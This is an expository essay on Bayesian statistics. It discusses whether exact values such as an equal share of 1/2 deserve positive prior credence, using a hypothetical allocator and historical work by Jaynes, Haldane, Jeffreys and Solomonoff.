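Whether a grid's spacing is reasonable depends on what its values mean. If 0.5 means exactly 0.5, the prior puts all its credence on the listed values, so the observer has ruled out 0.503 before seeing any data. If 0.5 means everything from 0.495 to 0.505, the credence belongs to that whole range, and the observer still has to decide how much of it to give to exactly 0.5. The coarse grids in the table seem to give decisive results because they leave out values near 1/2 that the data can't rule out.

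The spacing is meaningful if the possible settings are limited. For example, if the allocator has a dial with eleven positions, the first row of the table is correct. Without such a limit, the observer has no reason to stop at any particular spacing, and as the spacing shrinks, the credence in 1/2 goes to zero both before and after the data.

One way to stop is to set the size of a jump equal to the credence in a small range. *Bayesian Tests of Symmetry for the Generalized von Mises Distribution* (Salvador and Gatto, 2020) does this for directional data, such as the headings of birds in flight. It starts with a smooth prior, finds the credence this prior gives to a small range around the value that would make the distribution symmetric, and assigns that much credence to the exact value. For the allocator, a uniform density and a range of width 0.01 would give a jump of 0.01 at 1/2.

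This does produce a jump, but the jump still shrinks in proportion to the width of the range. Salvador and Gatto say the range should not be too small and cite the advice that values inside it should be indistinguishable from the exact one. If that means indistinguishable by the data, an observer who plans to collect a million items should start with a smaller credence in equal shares than one who plans to collect a hundred, even though both know the same things about the allocator.

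If the observer instead chooses a jump of 0.2 because a designer might well have used a rule of equal shares, the spacing of the grid no longer matters. Exactly 1/2 keeps a credence of at least 0.2 whether the observer divides the remaining 0.8 among a hundred values or a million.

### The choice of scale

If an observer gives equal credence to equal ranges, the resulting credences depend on how the observer measures the objective, so the rule is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose the designer types a number s between 0 and 1 into the allocator's settings, and Ann's share w is the square root of s. An observer who doesn't know s might spread credence evenly over s, while another who knows just as little might spread it evenly over w. The second observer has a credence of 0.1 that Ann's share is below 0.1. The first has a credence of 0.01, because w is below 0.1 exactly when s, which equals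 w², is below 0.01.

Neither density is wrong as a description of w. The observers agree on which shares are possible but disagree about which ranges count as equal.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this problem famous with a puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. If someone draws a chord at random, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle? A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. There are at least three natural answers:

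- If every distance from the centre is equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to fall on any part of the disc, the answer is 1/4, because the inner disc of half the radius has a quarter of the area.
- If the two ends of the chord are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With one end fixed at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the arc between the two opposite corners, which is a third of the circumference.

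The first two answers differ for the same reason that the two observers of the allocator do. If the midpoint is uniformly distributed over the disc, the square of its distance from the centre is also uniformly distributed.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, thought that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer. The wording doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, so the answer must stay the same if the circle moves slightly while the random lines stay put. Only the even spread of distances meets that condition, and it gives the answer 1/2. Jaynes calls this indifference between problems rather than between events. He argues that people can easily be wrong about which events are equally probable, but the statement of a problem determines which changes leave it the same.

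This argument is persuasive for chords, at least if "at random" means something like tossing long straws onto a small circle. Jaynes adds that only "microscopic" control over the tosses could reliably produce a different distribution. The allocator's observer needs a similar argument, but the wording of the question includes nothing comparable to the circle, which can be moved without changing the chord problem.

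Jaynes did propose one for an unknown chance such as w. He imagined a large population whose members hold different beliefs about whether an event will happen because they have read different newspapers. Everyone then receives the same new evidence, which by Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds, w/(1 − w), by the same factor. Jaynes argued that if the population as a whole was in a state of total confusion, the evidence should shift each person's belief but leave the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged.

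Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a constant to their logarithm. A density that is unchanged by every such shift must therefore be uniform over the log odds, which makes the density over w proportional to 1/(w(1 − w)). This density rises without limit near 0 and 1, and the area under it is infinite, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution.

Jaynes instead takes a uniform prior to describe someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, as his robot does. If one item goes to Ann and one to Bob, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior 1/(w(1 − w)) by w(1 − w), and the result is uniform.

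Jaynes's argument for the other density uses the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist immediately concludes that every sample will, but a uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Jaynes's density puts nearly all the weight close to w = 1 after one sample, although it still has infinite area. Jumps would represent the chemist's belief more directly, because the chemist already thinks that a compound either dissolves or doesn't. With a jump of 1/4 at w = 0, another at w = 1 and the remaining half spread uniformly, the chance that the next sample dissolves is 5/6 after one success. After ten successes, the credence that w is exactly 1 is 0.85.

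In Jaynes's method, the observer chooses which problems count as equivalent instead of choosing a scale. This choice is often easier to argue about, but it must still come from what the observer knows. A jump of 0.2 keeps its size on any scale, but the observer must still choose a scale for the other 0.8 of the credence.

### Scales without ends

Some scales, such as log odds, have no largest or smallest value. Log odds are zero at w = 1/2, about 4.6 at w = 0.99, and grow without limit as w approaches 1. The observer can't spread credence evenly along such a scale, because it contains infinitely many stretches of length 1. Their total credence would be more than 1 if each had the same positive credence, and zero if each had zero credence.

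The usual compromise is to spread credence evenly from −L to L for some large L. Any fixed range of width d then has credence d/(2L), which approaches zero as L grows. Shares from 0.01 to 0.99 span about 9.2 units of log odds, so their total credence is 0.46 if L is 10 and 0.0046 if L is 1,000. An observer who sets L to 1,000 can hardly be called ignorant, because they are nearly certain, before seeing a single item, that the allocator gives almost everything to one person.

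Jaynes accepts that complete ignorance on an endless scale is an idealization. He says that shifting the location from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula doesn't turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one, so real observers always know something about the limits. He treats the even spread as a starting point, to which an observer adds actual information to get a usable prior. This is sensible advice, but it requires the observer to choose L or replace it with something better.

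With a jump of 0.2 at w = 1/2, the credence in that exact value is 0.2 before any data arrive, however large L is. Once data arrive, a careless choice of L distorts that credence too. Suppose the observer spreads the remaining 0.8 in one of four ways, and 60 of the first 100 items go to Ann. The probability of that count is 0.0108 if w is exactly 1/2.

| How the observer spreads the other 0.8 | Probability of 60 items in 100 under that spread | Credence that w = 1/2 afterwards |
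|---|---|---|
| Evenly over w | 0.0099 | 0.21 |
| Evenly over log odds, L = 10 | 0.0021 | 0.57 |
| Evenly over log odds, L = 100 | 0.00021 | 0.93 |
| Evenly over log odds, L = 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.99 |

Sixty items out of a hundred is weak evidence for equal shares. The exact value does well in the lower rows because most of the alternatives are allocators that give nearly every item to the same person, and they predicted the data very poorly.

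Berger and Delampady describe the same effect for bell-shaped priors. As the spread of the alternative grows without limit, the posterior probability of the exact value goes to 1, which they call "ridiculous". They conclude that no density for the alternative can be called objective, and that the observer must at least judge how far the quantity is likely to be from the exact value if the two aren't equal. On an endless scale, a jump without a sensible density around it can therefore be worse than no jump, because being vaguer about the alternatives makes the observer more confident in the exact value.

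### Supposing an exact value

Observers also reason from exact values. They may want to know what else would be true of the allocator if w were exactly 1/2, or which of two exact settings it has if it must have one of them. With a smooth prior, this means conditioning on an event with probability zero, which observers may try to do by conditioning on a range and letting the range shrink.

In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Myrvold (2014) shows how finite intervals can give conflicting credences for exact values. Suppose someone picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and it turns out to be either 1/4 or 3/4. Equal ranges around the two values have equal probability, so each value seems to deserve a credence of 1/2. But the square root of the number is then either 0.5 or about 0.866, and on the square-root scale the density is higher at the larger value. Equal shrinking ranges on that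 scale give 1/4 a credence of 0.37 and 3/4 a credence of 0.63. The credences differ, even though the question is the same, because ranges of equal width on the square-root scale have unequal widths on the original scale.

With two unknown quantities, the problem arises even for a single exact value. Let t, also between 0 and 1, be the weight the allocator gives to speed over careful packing. Suppose the observer's credence is uniform over the square of all pairs (w, t). What should the observer expect t to be if w is exactly 1/2?

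One method is to keep only the pairs with w within e of 1/2, and let e shrink. These pairs form a strip of constant width, so every value of t is equally represented and the mean of t is 1/2. Another method is to keep the pairs with w within e × t of 1/2. These pairs form a wedge whose width is proportional to t, starting from zero at t = 0, so the density of t within it is 2t and the mean is 2/3. As e shrinks, both regions close in on the line w = 1/2, but the means stay at 1/2 and 2/3.

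An observer could arrive at exactly this wedge without contriving it, by measuring Ann's advantage per unit of t, as (w − 1/2)/t, and taking a range of constant width around zero on that scale. Jaynes warns in *Testing an infinite number of hypotheses* about ranges like this one, whose width varies with a second parameter.

The classic example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Someone picks a point uniformly at random on the surface of the Earth, treated as a perfect sphere, and the point turns out to lie on the great circle that contains the Greenwich meridian. The probability that it is closer to the equator than to a pole depends on which thin regions stand in for the circle. With bands parallel to the circle, the probability approaches 1/2 as the bands shrink, because half the circle's length is closer to the equator. With slices between nearby meridians, it is about 0.707, because each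 slice is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles.

Andrey Kolmogorov, who wrote the standard axioms of probability, concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is "inadmissible". Jaynes concluded that the term "great circle" is ambiguous until someone specifies the limit that produces it. Myrvold calls that confused, and he seems right, because a circle is the same set of points whichever bands shrink toward it. Only the conditional probability depends on the bands. Easwaran, whom Myrvold quotes, takes the more permissive view that a conditional credence depends on the set of alternatives to the condition, as well as on the claim and the condition.

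Myrvold also argues that observers rarely need such conditional credences to learn from data. An experiment has only finitely many outcomes that anyone could tell apart and record, so the evidence can always have positive probability, as the allocator's draws do. The problem arises only when the observer supposes an exact value that no draw could reveal.

A jump removes the ambiguity at its own value. If w = 1/2 has credence 0.2, the observer can condition on it in the ordinary way, dividing by 0.2, and the shape of the strip no longer matters. Suppose that t is uniform at the jump as well as in the rest of the prior. The wedge with e = 0.1 then gives t a mean of 0.548, and the wedge with e = 0.01 gives 0.506. In the limit the mean is 1/2, because the credence from the surrounding density shrinks to zero while the jump's stays at 0.2.

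The drawback is that the observer has to say how t is distributed when w is exactly 1/2. The density over the square doesn't determine this. Myrvold makes the same point about statistical models, where a distribution over one model doesn't determine a distribution over a special case of it. But the observer can defend an opinion about t. For instance, a designer who cared enough about fairness to set w to exactly 1/2 may also have cared about careful packing, and shrinking a strip around w = 1/2 doesn't supply that information.

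### Ten weights

Real objectives usually have more than one or two parts. Suppose the allocator gives each of ten considerations, such as need, merit and time spent waiting, a weight between 0 and 1. Under a uniform density, a cell that confines one weight to an interval of width 0.01 has a credence of 0.01. A cell that does so for all ten weights has a credence of 0.01^10, or 10^−20.

This is positive, as intended, but evidence would have to favour the cell over the rest by a factor of 10^20 to bring it to even odds. Halving the side of the cell divides its credence by 1,024. A cell with a credence of 0.01 would have to let each weight vary over a range of 0.63, which is too wide to pin down much about the objective. If the weights must sum to 1, only nine of them are free, but a cell of side 0.01 near the middle still has a credence of about 4 × 10^−13.

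These numbers come from the uniform density, not from anything learned about allocators. A designer could easily have chosen "Give need full weight and ignore everything else", which takes one short sentence to state, yet the uniform density gives the cell around it the same 10^−20 as a cell around ten arbitrary decimals. Whether small volumes are evidence about the goals that agents are likely to have is a separate dispute. If the observer puts a point mass of 0.05 on the need-only objective, its credence is 0.05 whether there are ten weights or a thousand.

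Some exact claims need more than a jump at a single point. "Merit gets exactly zero weight" fixes one weight and leaves the other nine open, so the objectives that satisfy it form a nine-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional space. The slice has no volume, so a smooth density over the full space gives it zero credence. The observer can assign the whole slice a credence of 0.1, but must then spread that 0.1 over the nine remaining weights with a second density, which needs its own scale.

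## Which exact values get positive credence, and how much

The rules of probability let an observer give positive credence to any exact value but don't determine which values should get it. Statisticians first faced this choice when they asked how anyone could come to believe a universal law. It is the same problem because a universal law about the allocator is a claim about an exact value. For example, if every item it will ever hand out goes to Ann, and this is no accident, then w is exactly 1.

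### A law that no evidence could support

Suppose the first n items all go to Ann. Under the uniform prior, the probability of n items in a row going to her is the average of w^n over all values of w, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + m in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m items go to Ann, given that the first n did:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

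This is a form of Laplace's rule of succession. It gives sensible answers for the next item. After twelve items to Ann, the thirteenth goes to her with probability 13/14, or 0.93. But for any fixed n, the formula goes to zero as m grows. After those twelve items, the probability that the next thirteen all go to Ann is 1/2, and for the next thousand it is 0.013. Even after a million items to Ann, the observer is still certain that Bob will eventually get one.

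The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed this in the nineteenth century. *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (Wagenmakers and Matzke, 2024) quotes his calculation that after a hundred successes, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next thousand all being successes. He called the result "at variance with all our notions" and treated such probabilities of success as minima that other knowledge could raise.

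Making the population finite doesn't help much. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a population of N things and gave equal credence, 1/(N + 1), to each possible number that have some property. If someone examines n of the things and all have the property, the credence that all N have it is (n + 1)/(N + 1), roughly the fraction examined so far. In a later example from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, someone who has seen one in a thousand of the feathered animals in England, all with beaks, would have a credence of about 1/1000 that every feathered animal in England has a beak. The law starts with a credence above zero, as it would under Jaynes's finite-sets policy, but one so small that no realistic amount of evidence can make it high. Jeffreys called this prior "a denial without evidence" that there are any general laws.

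### Wrinch, Jeffreys and Haldane

Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch answered Broad in a series of papers between 1919 and 1923. They proposed giving the law itself a positive credence that doesn't shrink as the population grows. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit them with this idea and with writing Bayes' rule in odds form, so that the posterior odds are the prior odds times the Bayes factor. But the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane seems to have been the first to calculate with a jump and a density together, in a 1932 paper.

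Haldane's example was the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size. If the genes for two traits lie on different chromosomes, exactly half of the offspring in a suitable cross show a new combination of the traits. If the genes lie on the same chromosome, that fraction can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in about 11 cases out of 12, so Haldane put a probability of 11/12 on exactly 1/2 and spread the remaining 1/12 evenly between 0 and 1/2.

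He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings show the new combination. This count has a probability of about 0.000013 if the fraction is exactly 1/2, and about 0.005 if credence is spread evenly over fractions from 0 to 1/2. These 400 seedlings are therefore enough to lower the credence in exactly 1/2 from 11/12, or about 0.92, to 0.028.

Haldane also dealt with a trait that nobody has seen in n cases. If the credence that its frequency is exactly zero starts at k, and the rest is uniform, it rises to

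(n + 1)k/(nk + 1),

which approaches 1 as n grows, however small k is. The same formula applies to an observer of the allocator who puts a jump of k at w = 1 and sees only Ann receive items. With k = 0.01, the credence that w is exactly 1 is 0.505 after a hundred items and 0.91 after a thousand.

One of Haldane's illustrations was the belief that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Within weeks of the paper's first reading, Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2. Because Haldane had set k below 1, he had left room for the belief to be false.

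Wagenmakers and Matzke work out what Haldane's method implies for predictions. The table applies their formulas to an allocator that has given its first twelve items to Ann.

| Prediction | Uniform prior | Jump of 1/2 at w = 1, the rest uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Next item goes to Ann | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| Next 13 all go to Ann | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Next 1,000 all go to Ann | 0.013 | 0.93 |
| Every later item goes to Ann | 0 | 0.93 |

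Jeffreys published his own tests in 1935. The first tested whether the same fraction of two populations has some property. He put half his credence on exact equality and spread the other half uniformly over all pairs of fractions. Suppose an observer applies this test to two allocators after seeing each allocate ten items. If both gave Ann five, the credence that they use exactly the same share rises from 0.5 to 0.66. If one gave her eight and the other two, it falls to 0.06.

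Jeffreys chose the figure of one half, rather than deriving it, for cases where equality and inequality seemed equally credible to him. He said that other cases call for other figures. In a late interview that Etz and Wagenmakers quote, he said his main contribution to statistics was the idea of putting half the probability on a constant being zero and spreading the other half over other values. He also acknowledged in print that Haldane had the idea first.

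### Popper's zero

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted the conclusion that Wrinch and Jeffreys had set out to avoid, that every universal law has probability zero. He still argued that scientists should prefer simple laws, but on the grounds that they are easier to refute, since a law with fewer adjustable constants takes fewer measurements to test. He could consistently believe that some laws are true, because a claim with probability zero can be true. At the age of 90 he told an interviewer that he had "no doubt" some current theories were absolutely true, though he wouldn't say which.

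Popper argued on logical grounds against giving simple laws the higher probability. A straight line is a special case of a quadratic curve, with one coefficient equal to zero. Whenever the straight-line law is true, the quadratic law is too, so the straight-line law can't be more probable. Likewise, "w is exactly 1/2" can't be more probable than "w is between 0.4 and 0.6".

This is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on the credence in the exact value. The mixed prior with a jump of 0.2 stays within that limit, since it gives the range a credence of 0.36. Moreover, Jeffreys was comparing mutually exclusive hypotheses, such as w = 1/2 and w ≠ 1/2, and logic allows any division of credence between those two.

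Some philosophers regard that reply as an evasion. Wagenmakers and Matzke are also uneasy about it and compare it to dismissing an arsonist's trial on a technicality. They would rather redefine a model's prior probability as how well we expect it to predict, relative to its rivals. This definition may help scientists who know that all their models are false. The allocator's observer doesn't need it, because the observer is asking whether w is 1/2 or something else.

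Reaching zero requires a further premise, for example that the instances of a law are independent. If each item goes to Ann with probability 0.9 regardless of the others, the probability of n in a row is 0.9^n, which goes to zero. But an observer who believed this could never learn from the allocator's behaviour. After a million items had gone to Ann, the observer would still assign probability 0.9 to her getting the next one.

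The philosopher Elliott Sober imagines dropping an infinitely sharp dart onto an endless line. Nobody would think it more likely to land exactly on zero than on any other point. Wagenmakers and Matzke concede that probability zero is right for values picked like this, at random and without background knowledge. They deny that scientific hypotheses arise this way, since nobody proposes that a loaded die lands on six with probability log(7/5) when there is no reason to choose that number. So the observer has to ask whether something less random than a dart throw could have fixed w.

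### Weights for an endless list

Several exact values may deserve a jump, and then the observer has to divide the credence among them. An endless list can't have equal positive weights, because their sum would be infinite. (Values that don't fit on any list can't all have jumps anyway, as the earlier counting argument showed.)

Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed listing the candidate laws in order of increasing complexity and giving them decreasing weights that sum to at most 1, a rule they called the simplicity postulate. The k-th law might get 2^−k, so the first gets 1/2 and the second 1/4. Jeffreys recalled Wrinch remarking that it must be possible to number the laws anyone could demonstrate. He later defended this by arguing that scientists can state any law they might want to test in a finite number of words, and that all finite strings of words can be put in a single numbered list.

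Many series of weights have a finite sum, and they treat the later entries very differently.

| Place on the list | 2^−k | (1/3) × (2/3)^(k − 1) | 6/(π²k²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 1 × 10^−18 | 0.00006 |

Jeffreys thought a reasonable series should fall no faster than the first column and no more slowly than the last. Wagenmakers and Matzke tentatively suggest the middle column. They expect the right penalty for complexity to vary by field, being heavy in physics and lighter in genetics.

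An observer of the allocator could reserve 0.4 of their credence for exact values and leave 0.6 for a density. If the kth place in the ranking gets 0.4 × 2^−k, the share 1/2, in first place, gets 0.2. The shares 0 and 1 should tie for second place, since ranking one higher would favour Ann or Bob for no reason, so they split 0.1 and get 0.05 each. Next, 1/3 and 2/3 get 0.025 each, and so on.

But why should 1/2 come first? Nothing in the mathematics prevents the observer from starting the list with 0.4127.

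Jeffreys measured the complexity of a law written as a differential equation by adding up the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. A quantity s that never changes obeys ds/dt = 0, which scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and one that changes at a constant rate obeys d²s/dt² = 0, which scores 4. All the laws with score m then share a weight such as 2^−m.

Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, complain that Jeffreys leaves unclear what he means by the simplest law and gives no real argument for choosing it beyond common sense. They also describe an example that shows why he needed some such rule. Adding a term to the usual formula for the distance a body has fallen produces a new law. If the term equals zero at every moment when somebody measured the distance, the new law fits all the measurements exactly as well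 as the old one, and there are infinitely many such laws. The data already collected can't distinguish between these laws, so the prior has to. The allocator's observer is in much the same position, since no feasible number of items would be enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.50000001.

Another proposal is to measure a law's complexity by counting its adjustable constants. Steven Piantadosi found a counterexample, a formula with a single adjustable constant that can fit any scatterplot as closely as anyone likes. The constant stores the data in its hundreds of digits, so a good measure of complexity would have to take those digits into account.

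### Solomonoff's weights

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the algorithmic approach to prediction in the 1960s, used a measure that gives less weight to possibilities that take more digits to specify. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) explains it with strings of zeros and ones. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

One way to turn program lengths into weights is to feed a computer random bits from coin flips. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^−L. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, two different programs can't both come up, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Solomonoff's weight for a string is the sum of these probabilities over all the minimal programs whose output begins with it. For the allocator, the same method gives each value of w a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the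 length of the shortest program that outputs that value.

Every number that a program can compute to any desired precision then has a jump, including all fractions and numbers like 1/√2. Almost all numbers between 0 and 1 have no such program and get zero credence. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, presents Solomonoff's prior as a unique and universal choice that completes the Bayesian framework. He claims, among other advantages, that it can confirm universal hypotheses, which most continuous densities cannot.

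Suppose that in some language the shortest program for 1/2 takes 10 bits. Then 1/2 gets a weight of 2^−10, or about 0.001. Specifying one of the ten thousand four-digit decimals takes about 14 more bits, so 0.4127 might need 24 bits and get a weight of 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. A number with fifty arbitrary decimal digits needs at least about 166 bits, so its weight is at most about 10^−50.

If a change of language makes the shortest program for 1/2 longer by 20 bits, the weight of 1/2 drops to 2^−30, which is 2^20 = 1,048,576 times smaller. If every other value also needs 20 more bits, the ratios between the jumps stay the same. But if the new language has 0.4127 built in as a basic symbol, 0.4127 will start with far more credence than 1/2. Even if its program stays at 24 bits, 0.4127 will be 64 times as credible as 1/2.

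Neth makes the same point about predictions. In Python, a two-line program can print zeros forever, but printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a longer program. In a suitably perverse language, the second sequence would have the shorter program, and an observer who used that language would expect ones after seeing ten zeros.

Defenders of Solomonoff reply that enough data will overcome the effect of the choice of language. The initial disagreement between any two universal languages is limited because each can run a translator for the other, so the lengths of their shortest programs differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the output.

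The amount of data needed depends on the rival hypothesis. If the items split evenly, about 900 of them are a million times more probable under w = 1/2 than under w = 0.4127, which makes up for a penalty of 20 bits. The uniform density is also a rival, since a program can compute Laplace's predictions, and it takes far more data to overcome. Against it, the Bayes factor in favour of 1/2 grows only with the square root of the number of items, and reaches a million after about 1.6 trillion of them.

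Neth points out that no program can compute Solomonoff's weights exactly, so anybody who uses them has to approximate, and different computable approximations don't always converge as the data accumulate. An observer who uses a prior that can be calculated may therefore lose the guarantee of convergence. Hutter's word "unique" is hard to defend in any case, since the prior is unique only after somebody has picked the language.

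### Reasons for a jump in an objective

A more basic objection applies even with an agreed language. Having a short description makes 1/2 easy to write down, but it is unclear why that would be evidence about what the allocator is aiming at.

This seems right as an objection to simplicity in general. By 1936 Jeffreys himself was saying that the prior probability of a simple law comes from how often such laws have held up in the past. The success of simple laws in physics gives us a reason to expect more of them there, but that record doesn't cover what agents want. Whether simplicity helps in inferring preferences is a separate dispute. The observer needs to explain how this agent's objective could have ended up at exactly this value.

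Symmetry can justify giving an exact value positive credence, but it has to be a symmetry in the allocator, not merely in the observer's ignorance. An observer who knows nothing that distinguishes Ann from Bob should treat w and 1 − w alike, but the uniform density already does that while giving exactly 1/2 no credence. If the allocator can't tell Ann from Bob, swapping them changes nothing, so w must equal 1 − w, and therefore w must be 1/2. Haldane gave 1/2 positive credence because of a similar fact about chromosomes.

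The endpoints of a scale can also have positive probability. For example, an allocator might give some weight to merit, but if nobody ever supplies it with information about merit, that weight is effectively zero, however the rest of the objective came about. A limit can also put positive probability on an exact value when the influences on a weight vary smoothly. Suppose the sum of these influences has a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. If the weight equals this sum but is set to zero whenever the sum is negative, it is exactly zero with probability 0.31.

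Some exact values also deserve positive credence because somebody may have written the objective down. A designer who types a share into the settings has to stop after finitely many characters, and most people stop after two or three. This also answers much of the worry about the choice of language, because the relevant language is the one the designer used, which the observer can find out. If the settings accept whole percentages, there should be a jump at 0.33 and none at 1/3. Similarly, if an allocator is unsure what share the people it works for intend, and their instructions say "equal shares", it has a good reason to put a large jump at exactly 1/2.

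Some objectives have no such history. For example, the allocator might be an office of two hundred clerks where nobody ever chose a share, and w might be the average of their slight leanings towards Ann or Bob. Then w could easily be close to 1/2, and the observer might use a density with a sharp peak there. But nothing would make w exactly 1/2, so Sober's dart would be a fair comparison.

An observer who isn't sure which of these stories is true can work out the size of the jump from the credence in each.

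| Origin of the share | Credence in this origin | Chance it gives exactly 1/2 | Contribution to the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer typed it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The allocator can't tell Ann from Bob | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| It grew out of many small influences | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The jump at 1/2 is the total, 0.35. Another 0.25 goes to the other values a designer might have typed, and the remaining 0.4 is spread as a density. These inputs are invented, but people can investigate quantities like these. If the observer looks up forty similar allocators and finds that designers chose equal shares in thirty of them, the 0.5 in the first row should go up. The total is also about 350 times the 0.001 that 1/2 received from its 10-bit program, so a little knowledge about designers is far more useful here than the length of a program.

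The size of a jump should be whatever the value's possible origins would have justified before the data came in, even if the observer thinks of the value only afterwards. Suppose 4,127 of the first 10,000 items go to Ann, and the observer only then thinks of putting a jump at 0.4127. If designers can type four decimals and the observer spreads the 0.25 evenly over the ten thousand values other than 1/2, the jump should be 0.000025. Jeffreys suggested that, unless there is a reason to the contrary, hypotheses should get decreasing prior credence in the order in which people think of them. That would be a bad rule here, because the data suggested the number and would then count in its favour a second time.

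The observer can also learn about the origin without watching any items. If the observer finds that the settings have no place to enter a share, the first row of the table is ruled out, and the credence in exactly 1/2 becomes 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2. If the observer also finds that the allocator reads every recipient's name and treats the two names differently, that credence falls to zero.

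## How evidence changes credence in an exact value

If an observer assigns positive probability to w = 1/2 exactly, the data change that probability only through the Bayes factor for w = 1/2 against the density over the other shares.

### The Bayes factor for equal shares

Suppose k of n items go to Ann. If w is exactly 1/2, every sequence of n allocations has probability 1/2^n. Ann gets k items in C(n, k) of those sequences, so the probability that she gets k is C(n, k)/2^n.

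Under the uniform density, every count from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). This is because, on Bayes's table, the ball that sets w and the n later balls all land independently and uniformly along the edge, so the first ball is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the left-to-right order. Its place in that order determines how many of the later balls stop on Ann's side.

Dividing one probability by the other gives the Bayes factor in favour of exactly 1/2:

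B = (n + 1) × C(n, k) / 2^n.

For fifty items out of a hundred, B is 101 × 0.0796, or 8.0. Multiplying the prior odds by B gives the credences in the table. For example, a jump of 0.01 gives prior odds of 1 to 99. An even split of 10,000 items raises these to 80 to 99, which is a credence of 0.45.

| Items to Ann | Bayes factor for w = 1/2 | Credence after a jump of 0.5 | Credence after a jump of 0.01 |
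|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 8.0 | 0.89 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 80 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 5,100 of 10,000 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 5,200 of 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.0003 |

An approximation makes the pattern easier to see. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2026), in *A New Look at Bayesian Testing*, derive one for bell-shaped measurement errors, and it also works well for the allocator when n is large. Let t be the number of standard errors between Ann's share of the items and 1/2. Then

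B ≈ √n × e^(−t²/2) / (σ × √(2π) × c),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation and c is the height of the alternative density at the exact value. For the allocator σ is 1/2 and c is 1, so B is about 0.8 × √n × e^(−t²/2). With 5,200 of 10,000 items, t is 4 and the formula gives 80 × e^(−8), or 0.027.

### Slow confirmation and fast rejection

If w is 1/2, t stays small and the Bayes factor grows only as the square root of n, so a hundred times as much data gives ten times as much support.

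Following the items one by one shows why. Suppose the tally is even after n items. The uniform density then gives Ann a probability of 1/2 of getting the next item, exactly as w = 1/2 does, so that item leaves the Bayes factor unchanged. If Ann gets it, the density gives Bob a probability below 1/2 of getting the one after. If Bob then gets that one, the Bayes factor rises by a factor of (n + 3)/(n + 2). The gain is 50 percent on the first pair of items, but only 1 percent after a hundred items and 0.01 percent after ten thousand. It shrinks because, after many evenly split items, the updated density is concentrated so close to 1/2 that its predictions are nearly as good as those of the exact value.

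A false exact value eventually predicts the data less well than the density does. Suppose w is 0.52. As data accumulate, the density concentrates near 0.52 and predicts that Ann will get about 52 percent of the items, while the exact hypothesis still predicts 50 percent. On average, each item is then about 0.08 percent less probable under w = 1/2 than under w = 0.52, and these small differences multiply across items.

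| Items seen | Bayes factor for w = 1/2 if Ann gets 50 percent | Bayes factor for w = 1/2 if Ann gets 52 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 252 | 4 × 10^−33 |

These rates apply far beyond the allocator. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) credits the statistician Philip Dawid with essentially proving that the factor favoring the narrower hypothesis grows as the square root of the sample size when that hypothesis is true, and shrinks exponentially with sample size when the wider one is true. It adds that most papers neglect this result.

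The last column of the table shows that evidence can favor the exact value even when it is false. If w = 0.52, support for exactly 1/2 grows for about the first 600 items, and the evidence doesn't count against it overall until about 5,000. Mistakes in the other direction are rarer. If w is exactly 1/2, the chance that 10,000 items will give a Bayes factor below 1 is about 0.3 percent.

Some statisticians regard the slow confirmation of true exact values as a defect that a different density can fix. *Uniformly most powerful Bayesian tests* (2013) attributes the slowness to alternatives whose density, like the uniform density, is above zero at the exact value. These alternatives include shares like 0.5001, which predict almost the same data as the exact value does. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) reports that confirmation is faster if the density falls to zero at the exact value, and that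 the gain is larger the flatter the density is near that value.

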